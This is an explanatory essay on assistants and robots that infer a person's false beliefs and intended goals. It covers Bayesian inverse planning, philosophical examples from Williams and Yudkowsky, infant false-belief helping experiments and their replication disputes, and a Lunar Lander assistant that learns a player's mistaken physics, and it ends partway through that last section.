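# Helping people who are mistaken: assistants that infer a person's false beliefs and act on the intended goal

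## What it means to help someone who is mistaken

Helpers usually go by what a person does or asks for, which works as long as the person is right about the world. A person with a false belief can do or ask for something that defeats their own purpose, and a helper who goes along with it helps them fail. Developmental psychologists study how young children handle such cases, and roboticists and AI researchers build machines to handle them. Both groups are interested in theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others.

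*Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* (2022) gives an example. Alice puts a bowl in Cabinet 1 and leaves the kitchen. Bob moves the bowl to Cabinet 2 and leaves too. Alice comes back to make soup, takes a can from Cabinet 3 and reaches for Cabinet 1 while a robot called Pepper watches. She reaches there because she falsely believes the bowl is where she left it. Her intended goal, the outcome she is trying to bring about, is to make soup, and she needs the bowl for that. There is nothing wrong with this goal, and her reach makes sense given her belief.

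Pepper could comply with her mistaken action by opening Cabinet 1 for her. It could act around the error by fetching the bowl from Cabinet 2 and handing it to her, without first correcting her belief. It could correct her by telling her where the bowl is. It could make her belief true by putting the bowl back in Cabinet 1 before she gets there. Or it could do nothing.

Strictly speaking, putting the bowl back is a way of acting around the error, since Alice gets her bowl and never learns that anyone moved it. But it also leaves her with a true belief about where the bowl is. It makes Bob mistaken, though, because he left the kitchen thinking that the bowl was in Cabinet 2.

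An assistant that does nothing about a person's mistake is not necessarily neglecting them. In an example from *MindHelper* (2026), a project on household robots, a man named David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot stays silent while this makes no difference to him. Once the false belief keeps him from finding the apple, the robot takes the apple out of the refrigerator and gives it to him.

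### Other reasons to open the wrong cabinet

All of this supposes that Alice really is mistaken. The same reach has other explanations, and they call for different help.

She might simply be ignorant, meaning she has no belief about where the bowl is. An ignorant person may look anywhere or ask, whereas a mistaken person is easier to predict, because she goes straight to one particular wrong place, and less likely to seek help, because she sees no need to. Even infants seem to register the difference. In *False-belief understanding in the first years of life*, Scott, Roby and Smith review experiments in which infants watch an adult search for an object. When the adult does not know where it is, infants look equally long whichever place she tries. When she holds a false belief, they look longer if she searches where the object actually is.

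A false belief can also turn into ignorance. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), a theory-of-mind test with household stories, has explicit rules for this. Someone who is out of the room when an object is moved still believes it is in the old place. If they later search that place fully and rule it out, their belief becomes "unknown", unless they have learned of another place. "Unknown" does not mean they think the object is gone. So once Alice has searched Cabinet 1, she is no longer mistaken about where the bowl is, but she still needs to find it.

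A person who seems mistaken may instead want something an onlooker would not guess. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) describe a student, Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. The obvious explanation is that he wanted a book and wrongly believed the library was open. But he may have been almost sure it would be closed and needed the book badly enough to try anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be looking for the night drop box. Telling him it is closed would then be a nuisance. Beliefs and preferences are hard to separate because a few actions often fit several sets of preferences, as *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) points out.

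Finally, her hand may have slipped. Alice knows the bowl is in Cabinet 2 and wants it, but pulls the wrong door. She will notice the mistake herself, and she has no false belief to correct. Slips are also haphazard, whereas a false belief will send Alice to Cabinet 1 every time until something changes her mind.

Alice's error concerns the state of the world, or how things currently stand. People can also be wrong about its dynamics, the rules by which actions change the state. A crane operator may see where a lever is and still think that pushing it lowers the hook when it raises it. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, give everyday examples such as hitting a tennis ball into the net or skidding on an icy road, and cite a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. A person's internal model is what they believe the dynamics to be.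 Earlier methods mostly attributed poor actions to random noise or a known bias in planning. Reddy and colleagues start from the observation that an action that is poor in the real world can be close to the best available under the person's internal model.

The difference matters to a helper because Alice's error ends once she looks into the cabinet, while the crane operator's error affects every movement of the lever. The operator may never have put the error into words, so a single sentence may not be enough to correct it. But because it affects every movement, the helper has a great deal of evidence from which to infer it.

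### The goal behind the request

The claim that Alice "really" wants the bowl when her hand is on Cabinet 1 needs some defence, because it implies that the helper knows better than Alice what she should do next.

A well-known philosophical example of a mistaken person comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons*, first published in 1979. According to Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, it has been one of the most influential papers in ethics since. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it.

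Williams thought it very odd to say that a man who mistakes petrol for gin has a reason to drink it, and natural to say that he has none, although he thinks he has. Yet if the man does drink it, his desire and his belief explain why, just as they would if the bottle held gin. Williams declined to conclude from this that the man has a reason, because that would tie reasons to explanation alone and disconnect them from the agent's rationality. On his account, a desire gives a person no reason for an action if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person mistakenly thinks that the action would serve it.

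The petrol case can illustrate either half of that rule, depending on how we describe the man's desire. A desire to drink what is in this bottle exists only because of his mistake, while a desire to drink gin is sound but won't be satisfied by this bottle. Williams adds that the man who drinks is still acting rationally relative to his false belief, so we can stop him without judging him irrational.

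The second description is the useful one for a helper. The person would still want gin after discovering that the bottle holds petrol, so the helper can still act on that desire. Williams also allows that people can have reasons they do not know about, and in that sense Alice already has a reason to open Cabinet 2. But the unknown fact has to bear fairly closely and immediately on what the person is doing. Otherwise one should say only that the person would have a reason if they knew the fact.

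Unlike the man with the petrol, who is about to act, Fred makes a request. He is the simplest case in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay about what a very powerful AI should aim at. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky lists what a helper who knows this could do. The helper could correct Fred by advising him to ask for B, or by opening both boxes and letting him look. Handing him B would work around his error, while quietly moving the diamond into A would make his belief true. The helper could also comply and let Fred make his own mistake, so that he chooses more carefully next time. Finally, the helper could destroy box A with a flamethrower, which would block the error without getting him the diamond.

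Yudkowsky gives four reasons why giving Fred box A doesn't help him. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will predictably look back and wish he had picked B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and chose A only because he guessed that A was that box. And he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. All four reasons apply to Fred, but in other cases only some of them do. Suppose he loses box A on the way home, unopened. Its contents never disappoint him, but he still wanted the diamond and would have asked for B had he known. His intended goal is what he was after when he asked, whether or not he later feels disappointment or regret.

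Fred is an easy case because he lacks one small fact and would agree as soon as someone told him. Yudkowsky argues that in everyday life people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because they do it unreliably and are too fond of meddling in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky does not apply this rule to a genie. In his view, a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous and then grants it on Fred's orders has not helped him.

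### Working back from the action

Alice has not said what she wants or believes, so the helper must infer both from what she does. One method is inverse planning, which means looking for the goals or beliefs that would make her actions sensible.

The method uses a few terms from the theory of planning. The state is the current situation, such as the bowl being in Cabinet 2, the can on the counter and Alice by the stove. An action changes the state according to the dynamics. Reward is a number for how good or bad a step or outcome is for the person, so soup might add a lot and each walk across the kitchen might subtract a little. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the person believes the situation to be. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, use golf as an illustration. The state includes the ball's position and the score, an action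 is a choice of club and shot, and each stroke lowers the reward by one.

Ordinary planning goes from goal and belief to action. Inverse planning goes the other way, by Bayes' rule:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The last term, the prior, is the probability of each pair of goal and belief before the person acts. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability of the observed actions if the person has that goal and belief. Multiplying the two terms for every pair, then scaling the results to add up to 1, gives the probability of each pair given the actions. The symbol ∝ ("proportional to") stands for that scaling.

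The likelihood comes from a model of a roughly rational person. In both models by Baker and co-workers, the probability of an action rises with exp(β × value), where value is how well the action serves the person's ends. When the model includes beliefs, value is calculated for the world as the person believes it to be. A person with a high β nearly always takes the best option, while a person with a low β chooses erratically. The model allows for slips by leaving a small probability that the person chooses the wrong door.

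The probabilities in this example are invented. Alice wants either soup, for which she needs the bowl, or coffee, for which she needs a mug, and the helper initially considers the two equally likely. The mugs are in Cabinet 1. Bob moved the bowl to Cabinet 2 while Alice was out of the room, so the helper assigns a probability of 0.8 to her falsely believing that it is in Cabinet 1, and 0.2 to her knowing that it is in Cabinet 2. Alice then reaches for Cabinet 1. She would do this with probability 0.9 if she wanted coffee, whatever she believed about the bowl, and also with probability 0.9 if she wanted soup and believed the bowl was in Cabinet 1. If she wanted soup and knew the bowl was in Cabinet 2, the probability would be 0.1.

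| Goal | Where she thinks the bowl is | Prior | Likelihood of the reach | Product | After the reach | After reach and can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | Cabinet 1 (false) | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 44% | 86% |
| Soup | Cabinet 2 (true) | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% | 2% |
| Coffee | Cabinet 1 (false) | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 44% | 10% |
| Coffee | Cabinet 2 (true) | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 11% | 2% |

The products add up to 0.82, and dividing each by that sum gives the percentages after the reach. The reach alone leaves the goal uncertain, with soup at 45% and coffee at 55%. But Alice has also taken a can of soup from Cabinet 3. Suppose she would do this with probability 0.9 if she wanted soup and 0.1 if she wanted coffee. Multiplying each product by the matching probability gives 0.324, 0.009, 0.036 and 0.009, which add up to 0.378. Dividing each by the new sum gives the last column, where soup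 with a false belief is at 86%.

A helper who instead assumes that people know where things are considers only the two rows with true beliefs, each with a prior of 0.5. The reach then makes coffee 90% probable, and the can brings the odds back to even. Because this helper leaves out false beliefs, it cannot tell whether the woman wants soup or coffee, even though she has a can of soup and is looking for a bowl.

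A single action may be weaker evidence than these numbers suggest. In *MMToM-QA* (2024), a woman called Elizabeth wants a water glass and is about to open a microwave with no glass in it. A language model estimated that she would be 1.82 times as likely to open it if she believed it held a glass as if she believed it didn't. If the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand, the false one is now about 65% probable.

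People seem to reason in roughly this way. In a 2011 experiment by Baker and colleagues, participants watched a hungry student walk past a Korean food truck to see what was parked behind a building, find a Lebanese truck there, and turn back to the Korean one. According to the full model, the student had hoped to find the Mexican truck, which appears nowhere in the scene. This model matched participants' judgments substantially better than a version in which the student always knew where every truck was, though the analysis used only 16 people's ratings. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, had 100 people watch a player solve puzzles with hidden keys. Their model's ratings of statements about the player's beliefs correlated at 0.92 with the participants'. However, the player knew where everything was, so the result supports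 the model's account of how people infer beliefs in general but doesn't test it on false beliefs.

A real kitchen allows far more than four combinations. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the space of hypotheses can be infinite, and trains a language model to propose a few of them with probabilities attached. The helper considers what it would do under each hypothesis and weights those actions by the hypotheses' probabilities, rather than acting only on the most likely one. For Alice, fetching the bowl suits both soup rows, which total 88%, while telling her where it is makes a difference in only one of them, at 86%. But if she wants coffee, being handed a bowl would bother her more than being told where it is, so the helper has to consider how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

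## Infants who help an adult with a false belief

A helper who sees Alice reach for the wrong cabinet may need to know what she believes to tell what she wants. Some psychologists think children can work this out before they can speak in sentences. In the standard test of false-belief understanding, a character puts an object away and leaves, someone moves it, and the child has to say where the character will look. Children reliably get this right only from about the age of four. Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009), in *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, instead gave children a chance to help an adult. Infants start helping adults with simple problems soon after their first birthday, so a test based on helping can include children who are too young for the standard test.

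### Two boxes and a caterpillar

The child sits on a cushion a metre away from two wooden boxes, one yellow and one pink. A woman sits next to the child, and a man sits between the boxes. The man opens and closes both lids with interest, then leaves to fetch a toy. While he is away, the woman teaches the child to lock and unlock the boxes with a wooden pin. The man comes back with a stuffed caterpillar, shows it off excitedly for about a minute and a half, and puts it in one of the boxes.

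In the false-belief condition, the man then says he has forgotten his keys and goes out. The woman invites the child to play a trick on him. She moves the caterpillar to the other box, locks both boxes, giggles and gestures "Shh". In the true-belief condition, the man stays and murmurs "Aha" as he watches her move the caterpillar. He looks down to tie his shoes each time she locks a box with a pin, so he knows where the caterpillar is but not that the boxes are locked. He then gets up to close the door, so he ends up in the same place as when he returns with his keys in the false-belief condition.

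From here on, both conditions are the same. The man goes to the now-empty box where he first put the caterpillar and tugs twice at the lid, but it doesn't open. He says "Hm" and sits back between the boxes, looking puzzled and disappointed. He looks at the floor and at the child but never at either box, so his gaze gives no hint. The child can then help, and if the child hesitates, the adults offer encouragement in fixed steps. The experimenters record which box the child opens or touches first.

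The man tugs at the same empty box whether or not he saw the caterpillar being moved, so a helper has to consider what he believes to work out what he wants. If he watched the move, he knows the box is empty. He can't be after the caterpillar, so he presumably wants to get into the box for some other reason, and the helpful thing is to open it. If he was out of the room, he thinks the caterpillar is still inside. Opening the box wouldn't get him what he wants, so the helpful thing is to fetch the caterpillar from the other box.

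| Age | False belief: went to the toy | True belief: opened the empty box |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| 18 months | 18 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| 16 months | 20 of 25 | 14 of 25 |

The two conditions differed significantly at every age. The evidence from the 16-month-olds was less convincing, because their result in the true-belief condition, 14 of 25, was no better than guessing. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that these infants may have found it hard to resist the caterpillar, or that the ability is still developing at that age.

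The 100 infants in the lower two rows are fewer than half of those who took part. Another 44 did not help at all, 32 helped only with a parent's assistance, and 43 dropped out for other reasons, such as fussiness, mistakes by the adults, or trying to take the caterpillar out while the woman was moving it. Including the 32 who needed a parent's assistance makes little difference. At 18 months, 23 of 31 then went to the toy in the false-belief condition, and 23 of 29 opened the empty box in the true-belief condition. But no one knows what the 44 would have done, so the counts describe only infants who are willing to help a near-stranger.

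### Telling him instead

Some children also corrected the man. Seven of the twelve 2.5-year-olds in the false-belief condition tried to tell him where the toy was, as he tugged at the box or before, compared with only one child in the true-belief condition. Among the infants, who mainly pointed, 10 of 50 showed him where the toy was when he had a false belief and 4 of 50 when he did not. Six infants in the true-belief condition pointed at the pin on the box he was tugging at, compared with two in the false-belief condition. Pointing at the pin also gives him information, but it helps him open that box rather than find the toy.

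As the man came into the room, one 2.5-year-old told him where the toy had been moved. He still tugged at the empty box, as the procedure required, and she opened it for him. She seemed to assume that he now knew where the toy was and so must want something else. Buttelmann and colleagues left her out of the analysis because she had in effect switched conditions. Including her would not have changed which results were significant.

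She is only one child, but she shows how a correction can change the meaning of what a person does next. The adult's tug was a reason to fetch the caterpillar before she spoke and a reason to pull out the pin afterwards. This holds only if he took in what she said, but he was following a script.

Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012), in *Eighteen- and 24-month-old infants correct others in anticipation of action mistakes*, found that infants also intervene without being asked before a mistaken adult makes an error. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017), in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, repeated the task with 16 two-year-olds and 16 three-year-olds. A man puts a toy into the container at one end of a row of four and leaves the room. A woman comes out from behind a curtain, puts a finger to her lips and moves the toy to the container at the other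 end. When the man returns, he takes 30 seconds to walk to the table, so the child has time to warn him. In the true-belief trials, he leans in at the door during the move and says "Ok, I see".

Two-year-olds pointed or spoke up an average of 2.16 times when the adult had missed the move and 0.97 times when he had seen it. Three-year-olds did so 1.53 and 0.72 times. Both differences were significant. The difference in how many children gave any warning was less clear. Among the two-year-olds, 11 of 16 warned him when he had missed the move and 5 of 16 when he had seen it, while among the three-year-olds the numbers were 9 and 7. Much of the effect therefore lies in how many times individual children warned him.

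A warning like this doesn't require the child to attribute a false belief, because someone who doesn't know where the toy is would need the same information. Knudsen and Liszkowski tried to separate the two explanations in a second 2012 paper, *18-Month-Olds Predict Specific Action Mistakes Through Attribution of False Belief, Not Ignorance*. They used two locations and looked at whether the adult's belief about which one held her toy affected which one infants told her about. They concluded from three experiments that 18-month-olds foresee the specific mistake a person is about to make.

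### A spoon in the block box

In all these tests someone moves an object, so a child might pass them with a simple rule, such as "people look for things where they last saw them". The sneaky behaviour in the false-belief condition might also draw attention to the toy. In *Eighteen-month-olds understand false beliefs in an unexpected-contents task*, Buttelmann, Over and colleagues (2014) designed a helping test that avoids both problems.

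An experimenter and her assistant open three boxes with pictures of toy blocks on them. Each contains a block, and the experimenter builds a small tower. The fourth box looks the same but contains a spoon. The assistant opens it while the experimenter is either present (the true-belief condition) or out of the room (the false-belief condition). In both conditions, the assistant is openly surprised and puts the box back on the shelf. The experimenter then comes in with an empty bowl, sets it beside the tower, reaches towards the fourth box and says that she needs "it". The assistant uncovers another block and another spoon and asks the infant to get it for the experimenter.

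The experimenter wants a spoon, perhaps for her bowl, if she knows what is in the box, and a block if she doesn't. Twelve of 18 infants gave her the spoon in the true-belief condition, and 12 of 18 gave her the block in the false-belief condition. This difference is barely significant (p = 0.046). Another 21 infants were excluded, 11 of them because they took an object for themselves or gave it to a parent. Including those 11 weakens the result (p = 0.092).

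Buttelmann and colleagues argue that infants would need more than one simple rule to produce these results. "People expect what the picture shows" gives the right answer when the adult has a false belief, but infants would need another rule when her belief is true. However, the single rule "give her the kind of thing she last saw come out of such a box" might cover both conditions. That was a block if she had been out of the room and a spoon if she had not. The 2014 paper also leaves open whether infants keep track of what a person has experienced rather than what she believes.

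Toddlers also seem to allow for false beliefs when the mistaken person is the helper. In *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022), agents opened different boxes for someone who wanted a particular toy. When the agents had not seen the toys move, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box that had originally held the wanted toy. The toddlers seem to have judged the agents by their intentions.

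### Helping without attributing a belief

Josef Perner, a psychologist who helped devise the standard false-belief test in the 1980s, had argued that infants' grasp of false beliefs can guide their looking but not their deliberate actions. Helping is a deliberate action, so the 2009 results were a problem for this view. In 2018 Perner co-wrote the main challenge to those results, *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*, with Priewasser, Rafetseder and other colleagues.

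They first repeated the original test with 28 children aged 20 to 32 months. David Buttelmann visited the laboratory and commented on videos of the procedure. In the false-belief condition, 13 of 14 children went to the toy, including two who first opened the empty box, showed it to the adult, and then took the caterpillar from the other box. In the true-belief condition, only 6 of 14 opened the box she was tugging at, and most of the children seemed unsure what she wanted. The difference between the conditions was in the expected direction but was not significant on a two-tailed test (p = 0.077).

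While running the test, Priewasser and colleagues noticed that the two conditions differed in more than the adult's belief. In the false-belief condition, the assistant dares to move the toy only in secret, which suggests that it belongs to the absent adult. She was playing with it and left only to get her keys, so she will probably want it back. The secret move also looks like the start of a game of hide-and-seek. In the true-belief condition, the adult watches someone else handle the toy and doesn't object, so perhaps it isn't hers or she has lost interest in it.

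Children might respond to these differences without considering beliefs at all. This suggestion comes from a theory called teleology, which holds that young children explain actions by facts about the situation, including facts about what would be good, and not by what anyone thinks or wants. Priewasser and colleagues give the example of a birthday party where it starts to rain. The cake would be better off under a nearby shelter, so anyone at the party has a reason to move it there, whatever they believe about the weather.

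The child in the false-belief condition could reason in the same way. It would be good for the adult to have her caterpillar back, and the caterpillar is in the other box. Her tugging at the empty box is a mistake simply because the toy isn't there, so the child fetches it. In the true-belief condition, nothing suggests that she is coming back for the toy, so when she tugs at a box, the child can think of nothing better to do than open it.

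### The third box

Priewasser and colleagues added a third box to tell the two explanations apart. The toy starts in box A, and the assistant moves it to box B. Box C never holds it. In the false-belief condition, the adult is away during the move, then comes back and tugs at C. She believes the toy is in A, so by the original study's reasoning she must want C for some reason other than finding the toy, and a child who attributes beliefs to her should open C. A child who reasons teleologically should still go to B, because everything that happened before the adult left suggests that she will want her toy.

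| Condition | Went to the toy (B) | Opened the box she tugged at (C) | Opened the other empty box (A) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New false belief | 18 | 6 | 2 | 26 |
| New true belief | 8 | 12 | 7 | 27 |

The abstract gives 54 children for this experiment, but the text reports 53 in the two new conditions. Another 37 took part in three-box versions of the original conditions, for a total of 90. Two of the 18 children who went to the toy had first opened C to show the adult that it was empty. Counting them by the first box they touched would make the split between B and C 16 to 8 instead of 18 to 6.

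Priewasser and colleagues measured the support for each theory with a Bayes factor, the probability of the data under the theory divided by their probability if children have no preference between boxes B and C. They used the 24 children who chose B or C. For belief attribution, the prediction came from the original true-belief condition, where 30 of 37 children aged 18 months or 2.5 years had opened the box the man tugged at. The factor was 0.00076, so the result was about 1,300 times more probable if children have no preference than if they behave like that group. For teleology, the prediction came from the original false-belief condition, where 28 of 37 had gone to the toy. The factor was 17.86, in favour of the theory. Children were drawn to whichever box stood in the middle, but leaving out those choices still gives factors of 0.005 for belief attribution and 9.09 for teleology.

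The first of these factors is less decisive than it looks, because it relies on the strong preference for the tugged-at box in the original true-belief condition. Priewasser and colleagues repeated that condition and did not find this preference. If the prediction is based instead on their new true-belief condition, where 12 children opened C and 8 went to B, the same calculation gives a factor of about 0.9, which favours neither side.

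The direct comparison between the two new conditions is better evidence. Significantly more children went to the toy when the adult had missed the move (18 of 26) than when she had seen it (8 of 27; p = 0.006). She tugged at box C in both conditions, and she didn't think the toy was there in either. Something other than a false belief about the box she was tugging at must have led the children to the toy, and it probably influenced them in the two-box test as well.

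### Does the child already know what she wants?

Allen (2015), in *How to help*, had raised a similar doubt. Some of the 2.5-year-olds told the man where the toy was before he touched a box, but if children infer his goal from the tug, they should not know what he wants until he tugs. Allen thought the trick itself had led them to expect him to come back and look for the toy.

Allen tested 70 children aged three to five. In a repeat of the false-belief condition, 84% went to the toy. In Allen's "clairvoyance" condition, the adult came back and tugged at the box containing the toy, although he should have thought it was empty. Allen argued that children who used his false belief should conclude that he wanted an empty box and direct him to the other one, but 82% opened the box with the toy. Priewasser and colleagues were not persuaded, because a person who tries to open a box he thinks is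 empty may want that particular box. Also, a child who simply complied with the tug would open the same box as one who wanted to give him the toy.

Allen's third condition is more informative. The adult says that Oscar the Grouch is going around taking toys, and hides several in one box, filling it. While he is out, the assistant and the child move them all to the other box. He comes back with his arms full of more toys and tugs at the full box, which he thinks is empty. He evidently needs somewhere to put the toys, so the right help is to open the empty box. Of the three-year-olds, 88% opened the full box, compared with 43% of the four-year-olds and 25% of the five-year-olds. Most of the five-year-olds did not open the full box, though there were only about eight children in each age group. They may have attributed a false belief to him, or just seen that a man with his arms full needs an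 empty box.

The philosopher Pierre Jacob defended the original interpretation in *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?*, a 2017 post on the website Cognition and Culture. He first objects that the teleological account tacitly assumes children understand beliefs. A child can't see the assistant's behaviour as sneaky, he argues, without understanding that the assistant means to give the adult a false belief. Jacob also thinks a true teleologist should be baffled by an adult who tugs at an empty box, since, given the facts, the adult has no reason to.

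Perner and two co-authors replied in a comment on the post that young children enjoy hide-and-seek without understanding deception, and often don't realise they should keep the hiding place secret. The child doesn't need to know why the adult went to the empty box, only that the adult won't find the toy there.

Jacob's other objection concerns the three-box test. In the original true-belief condition, the man tugs at a box he has used before, so children can suppose he has some further use for it. In the new false-belief condition, the adult tugs at a box she has never used. Children who attribute beliefs to her would find this puzzling and might rely on what they already know: she likes her toy and is wrong about where it is. If so, they would fetch the toy too, and the experiment could not distinguish between the theories.

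Whether this defence works depends on how sure the child is beforehand that the adult wants her toy. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the child is 90% sure the adult is coming back for the toy and divides the other 10% equally among the three boxes, since the adult might want to open any of them for its own sake. If the adult wants the toy and thinks it is in A, she will tug at C only by mistake, with a probability of 0.05. If she wants to open C, she will tug at it with a probability of 0.9. Multiplying each of these by the child's prior probability gives 0.045 for the toy and 0.03 for box C, so after the tug there is still a 60% chance that the adult wants the toy. If the child had been only 50% sure beforehand, the chance would fall to 14%.

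So children who attribute beliefs could still go to the toy if they were confident from the start that she wanted it. But that confidence would also lead them to the toy in the two-box test, whether or not they thought about what she believed. Perner and colleagues argued in their reply to Jacob that if children can reach the right answer without attributing a false belief, reaching it doesn't show that they attributed one.

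A third possibility, between these two, is that the child may think the adult simply doesn't know where the toy is. Buttelmann and colleagues had considered this and rejected it. They argued that a child who thought the adult had no belief about the toy's location would have no reason to fetch it. If children fetched the toy simply because they found it attractive, they should have done so in the true-belief condition too.

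Powell and colleagues answer that a child who sees that an adult doesn't know where her toy is can infer that the adult is looking for it, whichever box she tries. This would also explain the three-box result. In the invented example, an adult who doesn't know where the toy is might try any of the three boxes, and if she tugged at C, the chance that she wants the toy would be 91%.

### The replication record

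Other laboratories have repeated the two-box test, mostly in its false-belief condition, with mixed results. Powell and colleagues tested 94 infants of about 18 months, and 59 (63%) went to the toy, significantly more than half. But the researchers did not run the true-belief condition, so they can't say how many infants would have gone to the toy even if the adult had known where it was.

Crivello and Poulin-Dubois (2018) did not replicate the effect. In their first experiment, with 41 infants aged 18 months, 37% went to the toy. In the second, with 97 infants, 58% did, which is not reliably more than half. The infants sat at a table, much closer to the boxes than in the original study. In *Invited Commentary*, Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate (2018), three of the researchers behind the early findings, defend those findings and suggest that procedural differences may explain many of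 the failed replications. They worried that the infants in this study were so close to the boxes that they might grab one on impulse.

Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues replied in *Do infants understand false beliefs?* that few infants had touched both boxes at once, which would have been a clear sign of impulsiveness. They had moved the test to a table because so many infants in the original study had refused to walk over and help. Infants who have to walk can also change their minds on the way, as some did in 2009, although the paper does not report how many.

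Poulin-Dubois and colleagues also describe a group of partial replications, including the one by Priewasser's team, in which children behave differently in the two conditions but don't choose the expected box more often than chance in each. This pattern would be expected if children distinguish people who know from people who don't, but it is also compatible with their attributing false beliefs. Attempts to repeat another interactive test, without the differences in motivation that complicate the caterpillar test, had given only negative results.

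The disagreement extends to studies that measure where infants look and for how long. Baillargeon and colleagues count more than 30 published reports, using 11 methods, that support false-belief understanding in children aged 6 to 36 months. Their critics object that 11 of the 15 papers using one of the main methods came from Baillargeon and former students, and that negative results had often gone unpublished. In one experiment, infants showed the same pattern of looking when a toy crane replaced the person.

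Powell and colleagues ran two looking experiments, with 43 and 79 infants of about 18 months. When an adult had a false belief about where an object was, infants looked about equally long whether she reached for where she had left it or where it now was. Scott and colleagues' review suggests that infants would respond this way if the adult simply didn't know where the object was. Powell's team think that infants of this age may keep track of who knows what without consistently representing what a mistaken person believes. They note a similar pattern in macaques.

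Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, reported the first large result from a collaboration of many laboratories that included researchers from both sides of the dispute. They measured where 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults looked in anticipation of what an agent would do, when the agent either knew or did not know the relevant facts. Adults looked differently in the two cases. Toddlers' looks did not differ in the predicted way, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated actions from an agent's goal.

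This experiment tested whether toddlers distinguish someone who knows from someone who doesn't. It did not test false belief or involve helping, so it can't settle whether the infants in Leipzig understood that the man was mistaken. But it makes the early findings look less secure, because recognizing ignorance should be easier than recognizing a false belief. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the toddlers lack the ability or the test failed to bring it out.

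### What a helper can do with the goal alone

The teleological account describes a way of helping that works, whatever infants turn out to understand. The helper needs to know the person's goal and the actual situation, and to notice that the person's action won't achieve that goal. It can then help without knowing what the person believes. Bringing the caterpillar from the other box is the right help whether the adult has a false belief about where it is, has no idea where it is, or pulled the wrong lid by accident.

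But such a helper has to infer the goal from something other than the mistaken action. In the experiment, it could use the adult's play with the caterpillar, as it could use the man's armful of toys in Allen's. Without such clues, a helper can infer the goal only by considering the action together with what the person believes.

The helper may also be too ready to assume the obvious goal. In the true-belief condition, 11 of the 25 infants aged 16 months went to the caterpillar, although the man had watched it move and chosen the other box. Young children often do the same in hide-and-seek, showing the seeker where to look and spoiling the game.

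A helper who knows only that someone wants a toy can tell them where it is, but may be telling them something they already know. To warn them away from the wrong box before they reach for it, the helper must also know which box they think holds the toy.

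## A game assistant that learns the player's mistaken physics

In Lunar Lander, a simple video game, players make errors like the crane operator's, repeating them each time they use the controls. The player fires two side thrusters and a main engine to land a spacecraft between two flags, and new players often crash. Reddy and colleagues observed that new players seem to fly as though gravity were weaker than it is. They built an assistant that estimates the physics a player expects, then alters the player's commands so that the craft responds more as expected. The assistant compensates for the error without telling the player anything.

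### Why a bad move can be a good one

An invented game with simpler physics shows how the estimate works. A cart stands on a track of numbered cells, and the player has to stop it on a flag. At each turn the player can tap a button, nudge it or wait, and a switch sets the direction. A tap moves the cart two cells and a nudge moves it one. But the player believes a tap moves the cart one cell and a nudge is too weak to move it. When the cart is one cell short of the flag, the player taps and overshoots.

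A helper who assumes that the player knows the controls has to put this down to carelessness, or conclude that the player wanted the cell beyond the flag. Reddy and colleagues' model allows for another explanation. It gives the probability that a player in state s chooses action a:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

The sum covers every action a′ open to the player. This is the rule from inverse planning under which better actions are exponentially more likely, with β absorbed into the size of the rewards. Q, the soft Q function, measures how much reward the player can expect from the action and everything after it. It obeys the soft Bellman equation:

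Q(s, a) = average of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] over the next states s′ that T predicts

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

R is the reward for the step, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. V is the soft value of a state. It is a little higher than the Q of the best action there, and the gap grows when the player has several good options. T is the dynamics. Earlier methods usually used the real dynamics for T, but Reddy and colleagues used the player's internal model.

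Suppose the player has one move left and gets 2 points for stopping on the flag. There are no later moves, so Q is the number of points the player expects from this one. One cell short of the flag, a player with the false belief expects 2 points from a tap and none from a nudge or from waiting. The probability of a tap is then exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1 + 1), or 79%. For a player who knows the real physics, it is 11%, because the best move is a nudge. One tap is about 7 times as probable if the player has the false belief, and three taps in three such positions are about 400 times as probable.

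Moves made further from the flag are evidence too. With two cells to go and two moves left, the player expects the first tap to score no points but to leave the cart one cell short. The soft value of that position is log(exp(2) + 1 + 1), about 2.24. After a nudge or a wait, the player would expect to be two cells short with one move left, where the soft value is only log 3, about 1.10. Ignoring the discount, the probability of a tap is 61%.

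### Finding the physics that makes the play sensible

The assistant has to work in the opposite direction, from a record of play to the T that explains it. The player's expectations show only in their choice of actions. Engineers usually learn a machine's dynamics by fitting a model to many records of a state, the action taken and the state that followed. Here that method would not recover the player's beliefs, because every tap on record moved the cart two cells, whatever the player expected.

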